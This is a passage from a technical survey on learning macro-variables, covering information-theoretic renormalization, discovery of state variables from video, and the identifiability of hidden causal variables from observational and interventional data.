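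The physicist still has to choose how to group the parts, and a bad choice ruins the procedure. Removing every second spin works perfectly in the chain, but on a square grid it immediately creates interactions between distant spins and among many spins at once. A majority vote within each block of four spins works better there. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, conclude from such cases that no single grouping rule suits every system, and that the "correct" variables are those that make the resulting theory simple.

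### Learning how to group

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a way for an algorithm to find the rule. They divide the system into a small block V, a buffer zone around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. The algorithm then looks for a summary H of the block that maximizes

I(H : E) = Σ P(h, e) log [P(h, e) / (P(h) P(e))],

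where the sum runs over all values of H and E. This is the mutual information between the summary and the environment, or how much each reveals about the other. The buffer matters because a spin has a lot in common with its immediate neighbours that has nothing to do with the system at large. H also has to be small, since otherwise the best summary would be the whole block.

The algorithm starts with samples of the system in thermal equilibrium, the state it settles into if left alone. Neural networks estimate the probabilities and adjust the summary. The algorithm then applies the rule to all the samples to produce samples of a coarser system, and repeats the process on those.

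Koch-Janusz and Ringel tested the method on two models with known answers. For blocks of four spins on the square grid, it learned a summary that depended equally on all four, which matches the majority vote. After up to four rounds on grids of 128 by 128 spins, they estimated the critical temperature to within 1%. They also estimated a number that describes how fast correlations spread near that temperature, getting 1.0 ± 0.15 against an exact value of 1.

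The other test was harder because the correct macro-variables don't resemble the micro-variables. In the dimer model, dominoes cover a grid so that every point lies under the end of exactly one domino. Physicists had shown by a chain of mathematical mappings that the large-scale variables behave like the horizontal and vertical components of an electric field. The algorithm found these fields from samples of the dominoes alone. It also ignored pairs of strongly linked spins that the researchers had added as a distraction, which formed a conspicuous regular pattern but carried no information about distant parts of the system. A similar network trained to reproduce the samples learned quite different features, so ordinary compression would not have been enough to find the fields.

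With two summary variables, however, the algorithm returned the vertical field and the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields. Subtracting the first from the second gives the horizontal field, so the pair preserves the same information as the two components. The method identified what information to keep, but not how to divide it into separate variables.

Lenggenhager and colleagues later explained why the best rule depends on the system. In a chain with K = .1, keeping one spin of an adjacent pair preserves about half of the pair's information about its environment, meaning the spins beyond its immediate neighbours. A majority vote preserves only about 30%, because two spins often disagree and a coin toss has to break the tie. They also proved that if a summary keeps all of a block's information about its environment, interactions in the coarse system extend no further than those in the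 original. A summary usually can't keep all of this information, because researchers fix the block size and the type of summary beforehand. But in the chain, rules that kept more information tended to give simpler laws.

### Why distance selects a few quantities

In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) connected this criterion to the older definition of relevance. They proved that the best summary depends on the block only through its most relevant quantity when interactions are short-range, the buffer is large and the summary is very compressed. For the square-grid magnet at its critical temperature, this quantity is the magnetisation, and their numerical solutions closely matched the prediction.

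The reason is that correlations due to different features of a block fade at different rates with distance. Suppose the correlations due to two features start out equal, but one falls by 10% with every site and the other by 30%. After 20 sites they are at .12 and .0008 of their original strength, so the first is about 150 times stronger and a short summary should record only the first feature.

Time can play the same role as distance. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) looks for a compressed summary of a system's present state that predicts its future state. This resembles the search for causal states in computational mechanics, but with a limit on how much information the summary can hold. The paper proves that under strong compression the summary tracks the feature that changes most slowly, provided that the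 system's statistics don't change over time and its present state contains everything useful for predicting its future.

In one example from Schmitt and colleagues, random kicks push a particle around a landscape with two large valleys, each split in two by a low ridge. If the kicks are weak, the particle stays in its small valley for a long time, so a good summary has four values. If they are strong, the particle soon crosses the low ridge but rarely the high one between the large valleys, so two values are enough. The landscape is the same in both cases, so the right number of macrostates depends on the amount of noise as well as the shape of the landscape. Schmitt and colleagues also applied the method to satellite films of the atmosphere and to microscope videos of cyanobacteria, where it found a variable for how well the bacteria's daily rhythms were synchronised.

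Work on the spatial version continues, mostly on standard models. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) studies a field that takes continuous values on a grid. In each cell, a neural network keeps one variable and discards three, choosing them so that the discarded ones share as little information as possible. The paper cites a proof that this criterion is equivalent to Koch-Janusz and Ringel's.

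### State variables from video

Another approach is to film a system and look for its state variables, a set of quantities that fully describes its condition at a given moment. For a swinging pendulum, the angle and angular velocity are enough. A single colour video frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't record the velocity.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Their method has two stages:

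1. A neural network learns to predict the next two frames from the current two, passing the information through a shorter list of numbers. The researchers then estimate how many independent variables this list really contains.
2. A second network compresses the list to exactly that many variables, from which it must reconstruct the original list.

The estimate uses distances between data points. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the radius around a given point roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a surface the number quadruples, and with d independent variables it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ.

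A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, has four state variables: an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. The estimated number was 4.7, according to a press release from Columbia Engineering (2022). Ordinary rounding would give five, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, four, because positions and velocities come in pairs. This is sensible for a pendulum, but it adds an assumption from mechanics to a method that they describe as free of prior physical knowledge. The assumption is less obviously right for their unfamiliar systems, such as the fire, for which they report 24 variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) later found four variables for a real double pendulum but three for a fluid flowing past a cylinder, a result that rounding to even numbers would have excluded.

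The four variables for the double pendulum were hard to interpret. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the other two to any velocity, energy or combination of known quantities that they tried. Together, however, the four contained much of the right information. A small network trained on some labelled examples could estimate each arm's angle from them with an error of about 10 degrees, compared with about 17 degrees for the best simpler compression method they tried. Predictions using the four variables also stayed realistic for longer than predictions using larger sets of variables.

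When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables each time, but the variables themselves were different. One explanation is that prediction can't distinguish between descriptions that contain the same information, as with the fields in the dimer model. Taken together, the variables from two successful runs would put the microstates into the same cells, and the runs would differ only in how they split that partition into separate variables. The conclusion in the press release goes further, to the claim that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

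That difference matters for intervention. Someone can hold the upper arm of the pendulum still while the lower arm swings. This fixes two variables and leaves the other two free if the variables are angles and velocities, but it might mean changing all four scrambled variables together in a complicated way. The videos show the pendulum swinging undisturbed, so nothing in the data favours the variables that are easier to intervene on.

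### Questions and simple laws

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) tested a network called SciNet on simulated data and got more familiar variables. SciNet compresses observations into a few numbers, then receives a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a certain time, and has to answer from those numbers alone. For a damped pendulum, it stored the frequency and the damping separately and left its spare variables unused.

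Iten and colleagues' network had more help than Chen and colleagues' program. Iten and colleagues chose the questions, varied frequency and damping independently in the training data, and rewarded the network for storing statistically independent quantities. If heavily damped pendulums in the data had also tended to swing slowly, this reward would have favoured some mixture of frequency and damping. They acknowledge that they assume uncorrelated sampling, and they describe what makes a good representation as "a choice we have to make".

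In their best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them in later weeks. When the researchers required its two internal variables to change by a constant amount each week, SciNet represented the planets by their angles as seen from the Sun. In the simulation both planets moved around circular orbits at a steady speed, about 6.9 degrees a week for Earth and 3.7 for Mars, so these angles met the requirement and the angles seen from Earth did not. The requirement was enough to produce a Sun-centred description, but it did not give each planet its own variable, because the sum and difference of the two angles also change by a constant amount. SciNet in fact stored mixtures of this kind.

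Later systems search more explicitly for variables that give simple laws. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) extends SciNet to look for variables and equations together. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) does the same for video, on the grounds that the quality of the variables determines how simple and accurate the law can be. Simplicity is a reasonable guide in mechanics, where simple laws are known to exist. It is less useful where the true dynamics are complicated whichever variables are used, or where several sets of variables give equally simple laws.

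Real videos also contain movement that researchers don't want to describe. In *LyTimeT*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) designed a network to ignore background changes and reported that its variables stayed stable despite them. But a tree waving behind a pendulum is a physical system too, so researchers must decide whether to treat it as a distraction based on what the video is for.

### How objective are these variables?

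The renormalization group is the strongest evidence that macro-variables are objective. Whether a small change to a magnet grows or fades at larger scales is a fact about the magnet, and two physicists who group the spins by different sound methods should calculate the same critical behaviour. But this result depends on several conditions that come from outside the procedure or hold only in certain systems.

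The first step requires knowing which parts are neighbours. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's algorithm receives spins already laid out on a grid. If someone shuffled the positions, correlations might be enough to reconstruct the layout, because the nearest spins in these models have the strongest connections. An economy may have no such layout, because a factory can depend more on a supplier on another continent than on the shop next door.

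Symmetry also makes the problem much smaller. Every part of the magnet obeys the same law, so one rule can summarise every block, and the algorithm can learn it from all of them. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the mutual-information method as well suited to homogeneous spatial systems. Lenggenhager and colleagues extended their theory to chains whose couplings vary at random, but even these chains have the same statistics along their whole length. The parts of a city differ too much for one rule, since a rule that summarises a row of houses well would work poorly for a power station.

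The quantities must also fade at clearly different rates. If the two correlations in the earlier example fell by 10% and 11% per site, the first would be only 1.25 times as strong as the second after 20 sites, and a summary that dropped the second would lose a lot. Schmitt and colleagues' method still gives an answer in such cases, but the answer depends more on how far ahead the method has to predict and how much it may record.

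Someone also has to decide what counts as far away. Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features are meaningful only relative to a task. In the renormalization group, the task is to describe the system at large distances, so the distant environment corresponds to the chosen effect in causal feature learning. This choice is natural for a physicist studying a magnet, but it would not suit a doctor, who needs to know about a small tumour even though it has almost no influence on anything ten metres from the patient.

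### Equilibrium and intervention

The criterion is also based on correlation. Mutual information is the same whichever way the influence runs, and a confounder can produce it between variables that don't influence each other.

Even in a magnet, where the interactions are physical, setting a macro-variable can be as ambiguous as setting total cholesterol. An experimenter can make the majority of a block of four spins point up by turning either three or all four of them up, but four aligned spins pull harder on the neighbouring blocks than three do.

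In the theory of causal abstraction, *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses the map from detailed states to coarse states to determine which interventions the coarse model has to represent. Its strictest definition considers every potential intervention in a model, not just a chosen set. Few physical macro-variables are likely to meet that definition exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but applies only in equilibrium. If an experimenter suddenly pulls out a piston, the law doesn't apply until the gas has settled. The paper treats being able to ignore rare microstates as part of the purpose of abstraction, and measures the remaining error by averaging over interventions.

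Experiments on driven systems may narrow the gap. The method in *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (2026) uses a video and a separate record of the force applied to a system to learn how its hidden state responds. Since experimenters can choose the force, they can test such a model on forces that were not in its training data. But the force is a variable someone has already identified, and being able to push the whole system doesn't mean experimenters can set each hidden variable independently.

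Attempts to apply renormalization outside standard physics are at an early stage. *Diffusion-Guided Renormalization of Neural Systems via Tensor Networks* (2025) simulates clustered networks of neurons and repeatedly merges them in pairs. The total entropy stays roughly constant while the number of units falls, so the merging seems to preserve a lot of information. That does not show that a neuroscientist could use the merged units to explain or control behaviour. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) expresses the hope that information-based methods will find the right level of detail in complicated systems, where the symmetry and scaling arguments of physics don't apply.

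Most of what people care about belongs to systems of that kind. Some alignment researchers suspect that information that matters far away also explains why people share concepts, but the successes so far involve magnets, dominoes, fluids and bacteria. A promise can connect two people on different continents without involving anyone in between, so distance and size don't help much in deciding which microstates to group together.

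## Why can hidden causal variables not be recovered from observation alone?

Causal feature learning, computational mechanics and renormalization all build variables out of the measured data. Causal representation learning instead tries to infer the hidden variables that produced the data. Without further assumptions, these variables cannot be recovered even from unlimited observational data.

In the standard set-up, the hidden variables Z₁, …, Zₙ have a causal graph, and each is a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term Uᵢ:

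Zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Zᵢ, Uᵢ).

An unknown mixing function g turns the hidden variables Z into the data, X = g(Z). *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) assumes that g is smooth and invertible and that the learner knows the number of hidden variables, n. These assumptions make the problem easier, because each data point is compatible with only one setting of the hidden variables and so no information is missing. The learner only has to find out how to divide the information into variables.

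### What would count as recovery?

Suppose the data are pictures of a grey disc that varies in size and brightness. A program has recovered the hidden variables if one of its own variables depends only on size and the other only on brightness. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write this as

Ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(Z_π(j)),

where Ẑⱼ is a learned variable, π is a reordering and ψⱼ is any invertible function of one variable. They also describe a weaker standard, often a more realistic one, that only separates groups of variables, such as everything about the disc from everything about the background.

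Even the stricter standard, like any other, must leave the variables' order and scale undetermined. For example, a model can store the disc's area instead of its radius and calculate the radius before drawing.

The same trick works for any invertible function ξ of all the hidden variables together, as *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* notes. A model can store ξ(Z) instead of Z and undo ξ inside the mixing function, which leaves the data unchanged. Recovering Z therefore requires assumptions that rule out some of these functions. One natural assumption is that the hidden variables are statistically independent, as size and brightness would be if someone chose each at random. This excludes many mixtures of size and brightness, but not enough to recover the two variables.

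### Rotating the hidden variables

Let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent standard normal variables, which are bell-shaped with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

On a graph of size against brightness, u and v are axes at 45 degrees to the original ones. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are also independent standard normal variables. The cloud of points is round, so it looks the same along the new axes as along the old ones.

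The original variables are easy to get back, since z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2. A new mixing function can do this conversion and then draw the disc:

g̃(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2).

The model with rotated variables u and v produces the same pictures with the same frequencies as the original. But increasing u makes the disc larger and brighter, while increasing v makes it larger and dimmer. Each different angle of rotation gives another model, so infinitely many models fit the data perfectly.

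Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, which explains many measurements, such as the answers to a questionnaire, as weighted sums of a few hidden factors plus noise. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an intuitive reason for it. Means and covariances completely describe normally distributed data, but ten measurements have only 55 variances and covariances, which are too few to determine the 100 weights that relate them to ten factors.

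### Extending the argument to other distributions

The rotation by itself fails for other distributions. If size and brightness are uniform, the cloud of points is a square, and from 45 degrees it looks like a diamond. At the corner where u is highest, v has to be 0, so u and v are not independent. But a nonlinear mixing function can absorb a longer series of steps:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile.
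2. Replace each percentile by the value a standard normal variable has at that percentile.
3. Rotate the two normal variables.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

For example, if two uniform variables between 0 and 1 have the values .9 and .5, the second step gives 1.28 and 0, the rotation gives .91 and .91, and the last step gives .82 and .82. The new variables are also uniform and independent, but each depends on both of the old ones. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "rotated-Gaussian" construction in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021).

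In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density can be transformed by infinitely many invertible functions that keep their joint distribution the same but make every new variable depend on every old one. If a method correctly separates the variables of one model, its answer therefore mixes the variables of another model that fits the same data.

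Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999, slightly generalising a construction by Darmois from 1952. Darmois's construction can turn correlated variables, such as people's height and weight, into independent ones. It keeps height and replaces weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the person's weight. The construction could equally keep weight and replace height. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since independence alone would allow any measured variable to count as one of the hidden ones.

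### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods from 2017 and 2018 that were meant to separate hidden variables without labels. Each method trained a network to compress images into ten numbers and reconstruct the images from them, with a penalty that encouraged the numbers to be independent. The researchers used seven image datasets with known factors, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. They then scored how well the learned numbers separated the factors.

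The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

Some models did score well. The theorem allows this, because it rules out a method that works for all data but not one that happens to suit a particular dataset. The difficulty was finding the good models without knowing the true factors. When Locatello and colleagues chose settings on one dataset and used them on another, with a different measure of success, the result was at least as good as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have, which could lead some methods to the right answer in practice. But researchers would then need to know what the structure is and why their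 method favours it.

### Moving the arrows into the mixing function

Causal representation learning drops the requirement that the hidden variables be independent, because causes and effects usually aren't. This allows even more models. Suppose a camera takes pictures of a valley that show the rainfall R and the river level L. The level also depends on D, the water released from a dam, so that L = R + D. Let R and D be independent standard normal variables, measured as departures from their averages. At least three models produce the same pictures:

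- Rain influences the river level, and the mixing function draws both.
- Rain and dam water are the hidden variables, with no arrow between them. The mixing function adds them to get the river level before drawing it.
- The river level influences rain, through R = L/2 + N. The noise N equals (R − D)/2, which has zero covariance with L and is therefore independent of it.

The models differ in what they imply about interventions. If engineers pump water into the river to raise it by one unit, the first model correctly predicts no change in the rain, while the third predicts half a unit more rain on average. The second model has no separate variable for the river level.

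Normal distributions make the arithmetic easier, but the problem is general. Gresele and colleagues point out that Darmois's construction can turn any continuous hidden variables into independent ones, even if the original variables influenced each other. The construction can also reverse the causal arrow between rainfall and river level. Let V be the percentile of the rainfall R among pictures with the same river level L. V is independent of L, and L and V together determine R, so a model in which the river level causes the rainfall always fits. Observation alone therefore can't identify the hidden variables or the causal arrows between them.

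### Linear mixing

To get a unique answer from observational data, researchers have to restrict the mixing function, the distribution of the hidden variables, or both. Data can sometimes refute such a restriction but can't confirm it, because the constructions above provide unrestricted models that fit as well as any restricted one. The best support for a restriction is knowledge of how the measurements are produced.

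The oldest solution, independent component analysis, assumes that the measurements are weighted sums of independent hidden variables, at most one of which is normally distributed. This is plausible for microphones at a party, since sound waves add up. The method can recover the separate voices, except for their order and volume. It looks for the combinations of recordings whose distributions are least bell-shaped, because a sum of independent variables tends to have a more bell-shaped distribution than its parts.

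Psychologists began using a related technique, the Varimax rotation, in 1958. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025), it lacked a theoretical justification until 2023, when Rohe and Zeng proved that it works for factors with a certain kind of heavy-tailed distribution.

An analyst can check whether the recovered variables are independent and clearly non-normal, but linearity is often implausible. For example, averaging a picture with a disc on the left and a picture with a disc on the right gives two faint discs rather than one disc in the middle.

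Non-normal noise can also reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose the rain and the dam water are each 0 or 1, depending on separate coin tosses. The reversed model, which predicts rain from the river level, now has an error that is 0 when the level is 0 or 2, and ½ or −½ when the level is 1. This error is uncorrelated with the level but not independent of it, so the reversed arrow violates the assumptions. Ni explains that a correlation test would not detect this dependence.

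This test works if someone has measured the rain and the river level. If they are hidden, write Z = CZ + U, where the matrix C contains the causal effects and U the noise terms. With linear mixing X = HZ, the data are

X = H(I − C)⁻¹U.

Independent component analysis estimates the product H(I − C)⁻¹, but many pairs of H and C give the same product. For example, it can find the rain and the dam water without determining whether the river level is also a causal variable. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (Welch, Zhang and Uhler, 2024) lists several earlier results that fully identify linear hidden graphs with non-normal noise, but all of them also restrict which hidden variables affect which measurements.

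### Restricting how each variable affects the data

One such restriction requires "anchor features", measurements that depend on a single hidden factor. A questionnaire might contain two questions that measure only anxiety and two that measure only tiredness. Rotating the factors would make every question depend on both, which would violate the restriction. Moran and Aragam note that researchers don't need to know in advance which measurements are anchors.

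However, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the anchors are pure. If the first two questions actually measured anxiety plus tiredness, and the other two measured anxiety minus tiredness, normally distributed answers could have exactly the same statistics. The method would then return the sum and the difference as its factors. Researchers have to rule this out from the wording of the questions. This is harder with pixels, since almost every pixel depends on the lighting, the camera and whatever is in front of it.

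*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses sparsity to identify independent hidden variables even when they are mixed nonlinearly. Uniqueness is also a concern for sparse autoencoders, which describe a neural network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that these features can be interpretable without being unique.

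Gresele and colleagues propose a different restriction. They assume that hidden variables influence the data in unrelated ways, just as people at a party don't coordinate their positions relative to the microphones. Formally, small changes in two different hidden variables must change the data in perpendicular directions. This restriction excludes many of the known counterexamples, including Darmois's, but Gresele and colleagues don't prove that it always gives a unique answer.

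The condition can exclude an ordinary pair of variables, even though it looks reasonable. For a pale disc on a black background, position and brightness satisfy it. Moving the disc brightens pixels on one side and darkens them on the other, and these changes cancel out when compared with a uniform brightening. Size and brightness violate the condition because growing and brightening both add light in the same places.

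### Nonlinear causes with Gaussian noise

Welch and colleagues ask what passive data can reveal if the mixing is linear and each hidden variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus normal noise. Extend the river example so that rain R influences the river level L, which influences the flooded area F. The logarithm of the joint probability then contains the term

−(F − f(L))² / 2σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in F. Its curvature in the direction of F is constant, because no other term involves F. The curvature in the direction of L varies, because f is nonlinear. An algorithm can therefore find the last variable in the chain by looking for constant curvature, separate the earlier variables from it, and repeat the process on those.

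The algorithm finds the rain up to scale, but its second variable may be a mixture of the river level and the rain, and its third a mixture of all three. Welch and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the variables cannot be separated further. For example, F + 2L is also a nonlinear function of L plus normal noise, so it qualifies as a hidden variable just as well as F does.

They tested the method on simulations that satisfied the assumptions. In real data, an analyst could check whether the recovered noise looks normal, but the result depends on the scale of the variables. For example, if the river level has additive noise, its square does not. The assumption of linear mixing is needed to rule out such changes of scale, so the two assumptions have to be judged together. Ni also reviews the assumption that all noise terms have equal variance, which is even less suitable for hidden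 variables because changing the units of one variable can make it false.

### Hidden variables with two values

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* obtains a stronger result for hidden variables that are on or off, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. Two such skills, say fractions and algebra, have four joint states. Of the 24 ways to relabel these states, eight only swap the skills or reverse their values. The other 16 mix the skills, for example by replacing "has mastered algebra" with "has mastered exactly one of the two".

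Discreteness alone therefore leaves some ambiguity. The paper also assumes that each measurement depends on only some of the hidden variables. A test question that requires only algebra would depend on both variables after the replacement, which makes the mixed description less sparse. The paper proves that, under further conditions, the hidden variables are identifiable up to their order, except on a set of measure zero. As with the Causal Coarsening Theorem, cases close to these exceptions can still be hard to identify from finite samples.

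The paper's algorithm recovers the arrows only up to Markov equivalence, so it can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same conditional independences. With just two skills, it could find that they are related but not which one helps students learn the other. An analyst can compare how well models with different numbers of skills predict new answers. It is harder to check whether mastery is all-or-nothing, since a two-valued variable may fit the answers reasonably well even if ability varies smoothly.

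The impossibility results also assume that the data are separate snapshots. A film of the valley would contain more information, because independent hidden variables must be independent of each other's past values as well as their present ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that this added constraint can be enough to identify the variables even when the mixing is nonlinear. Interventions can also narrow the possibilities.

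## Which interventions and other data make hidden variables identifiable?

An intervention changes one causal mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. If a model has divided the hidden information into the wrong variables, a change to one true mechanism will often look like a change to several mechanisms, which gives researchers a reason to reject the model.

### When A causes B

The simplest case has one hidden variable, A, that causes another, B. In the valley example, A is the rainfall R and B is the river level L = R + D, with R and the dam water D again independent and standard normal. A camera takes three sets of pictures:

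- Ordinary pictures.
- Pictures from a wet season, when the average rainfall rises from 0 to 1 and the river responds as usual.
- Pictures from a period when engineers use pumps to set the level to a random value with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the rainfall.

The true model has two mechanisms, P(R) and P(L | R). The wet season changes only P(R), and the pumps change only P(L | R).

The reversed model, in which the river level causes the rain, has the mechanisms P(L) and P(R | L). It fits the ordinary pictures perfectly, with R = L/2 + N. But in the wet season, the average level rises to 1 and the equation for rain becomes R = L/2 + 1/2 + N, so both mechanisms change. With the pumps on, the variance of the level falls from 2 to 1 and the rain stops depending on the level, so both change again. Anyone who knows that each experiment affected only one mechanism can reject the reversed model.

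Two other models also fit the ordinary pictures:

| Model | Wet season | Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Rain → level | Only rain changes | Only the level changes, and it stops depending on rain |
| Level → rain | Both mechanisms change | Both mechanisms change |
| Rain and dam water, no arrow | Only rain changes | "Dam water" becomes correlated with rain |
| Rain → (rain + level) | Only rain changes | Only the sum changes, but it still depends on rain |

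In the model with no arrow, the dam water is L − R. With the pumps on, this quantity correlates with rain at about −.71, which is inconsistent with the model. The model with the sum is harder to reject because each experiment changes only one of its mechanisms. It fails because the pumps are a perfect intervention, meaning they set a variable regardless of its usual causes, but the sum of rain and level still depends on rain.

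A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. For example, engineers could widen the river channel so that L = R/2 + D. The sum R + L would then change from 2R + D to 3R/2 + D, which is also a soft intervention, so the pictures would not show whether the hidden variable is the level or the sum.

### Comparing how often a picture occurs

The same data can identify both variables even if the mixing function is nonlinear. Compare how often a picture x occurs in the wet season and in ordinary conditions. The camera is the same, so its distortions cancel out of the ratio, and so does the mechanism for the river level:

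log [P_wet(x) / P(x)] = log [P_wet(R) / P(R)] = R − 1/2.

A picture with R = 2 is about 4.5 times as common in the wet season as in ordinary conditions, while one with R = 0 is 0.6 times as common. A program that estimates this ratio therefore recovers the rainfall, regardless of the river's state.

The level can then be recovered from the pump pictures by taking percentiles at each rainfall, as in Darmois's construction. On ordinary pictures, this method gives the dam water, because that is what varies at a given rainfall. On the pump pictures, the level has the same distribution at every rainfall, so the percentiles give the level itself, up to a change of scale. This argument assumes that the program is given information about which experiment changed the rain.

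*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses log ratios of this kind to connect many identifiability results. Researchers can also use the ratios to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. In a wet season with the pumps on, a picture should occur with frequency P_wet(x) P_pumps(x) / P(x). A researcher can calculate this from the three existing sets of pictures without knowing the hidden variables, but the prediction requires the wet season and the pumps to act on different mechanisms. Yi and colleagues prove a general criterion for when two models that agree on the observed conditions must also agree on an unseen one.

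### The main results

Most of the basic theorems date from 2022 and 2023. Squires and colleagues (2023) showed that when everything is linear, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify them. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) allowed nonlinear mixing but kept linear relations with Gaussian noise among the hidden variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) dropped linearity entirely but required two perfect interventions on each variable.

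Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that researchers know which pairs of experiments affect the same variable, but not which variable that is. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that for interventions on single variables, this amounts to knowing which variable each experiment targets, except for the variables' names. Varıcı and colleagues obtained a similar result without assuming that researchers know the pairs.

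Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used pairs of pictures from before and after an intervention, with every untouched source of variation held fixed. If the intervention is to run the pumps, the rain is exactly the same in both pictures, so any learned variable that changes between them can't represent the rain alone. Such pairs are very informative but hard to obtain. A doctor, for example, can't observe the same patient on the same day with and without a drug.

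Lippe and colleagues applied related ideas to video. Their method CITRIS (2022) needs a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step, while BISCUIT (2023) needs only a record of an agent's actions, such as a robot's movements. Several views of one scene can also reveal the hidden variables that the views share.

Two theorems relax the requirement that each experiment affect only one variable: Ng and colleagues' own, and one by Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) in *Beyond identifiability*. In the table, "full recovery" means recovering the causal graph and all the hidden variables, up to their order and scale.

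| Work | Data | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires et al. | One perfect intervention per variable | Linear causes, linear mixing | Full recovery |
| Buchholz et al. | One perfect intervention per variable, unknown targets | Linear causes with Gaussian noise, nonlinear mixing | Full recovery |
| Von Kügelgen et al. | Two perfect interventions per variable, known pairs | Nonlinear causes and mixing | Full recovery |
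| Varıcı et al. | Two perfect interventions per variable, unknown pairs | Nonlinear causes and mixing | Full recovery |
| Brehmer et al. | Pairs from before and after perfect interventions on single variables | Nonlinear causes and mixing | Full recovery |
| CITRIS | Video with known intervention targets | No effects within one time step | The parts of each variable that interventions affect |
| BISCUIT | Video with a record of actions | Each action either affects a variable or doesn't, in a different pattern for each variable | Variables up to order and scale |
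| Multi-view methods | Two or more views of each scene | Views share some variables | The shared variables as a block |
| Ng et al. | Many environments with unknown changes, soft or perfect | Nonlinear causes with additive Gaussian noise, nonlinear mixing | Graph, and variables up to mixing with certain parents |
| Lee et al. | About log d experiments for d variables, unknown targets | Linear causes, linear mixing | Full recovery |

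All of these theorems have further technical conditions, and most of them assume unlimited data.

### Mixing a variable with its causes

Soft interventions usually leave more ambiguity than perfect ones. Ng and colleagues, comparing earlier work, report that soft interventions in Squires and colleagues' linear setting identify each variable only up to mixing with its ancestors (its causes, their causes and so on).

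Ng and colleagues' theorem leaves a smaller ambiguity. A variable can still mix with its surrounding parents, which are the direct causes that also directly cause each of its effects. If rain and river level are the only variables, rain is a surrounding parent of the level, because rain directly causes the level and the level has no effects. This is why R + L could replace L in the example with the wider channel.

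If we add the flooded area F, which depends on the rain only through the river level, the level can no longer mix with the rain. A model that used L′ = L + R would have to calculate the area from L′ − R, which would need an extra arrow from rain to area. So the level is identifiable up to scale. The area can still mix with the level, but not with the rain. Welch and colleagues' result for passive data left more ambiguity than this, even with linear mixing.

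An earlier result by Zhang and colleagues (2024) requires weaker assumptions about the hidden variables but leaves a variable mixed with its "intimate neighbours". These can include its effects, so the rain could be mixed with the river level. The result also recovers only the moral graph, which links two variables if one directly influences the other or they share an effect, but doesn't show the direction of influence.

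To get the directions, Ng and colleagues find the last variable in a causal chain by its constant curvature, as Welch and colleagues do. Nonlinear mixing would normally hide this pattern, but the mixing is the same in every environment, so researchers can separate out its contribution by comparing environments. For the chain of rain, level and area, the first of the theorem's two conditions alone requires nine environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways, and the second requires more.

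### Fewer experiments than variables

If each experiment intervenes on only one hidden variable, researchers need at least as many experiments as variables. Lee and colleagues avoid this requirement by intervening on many variables at once. For any two variables, the experiments must include one that intervenes on the first but not the second, and one that does the reverse.

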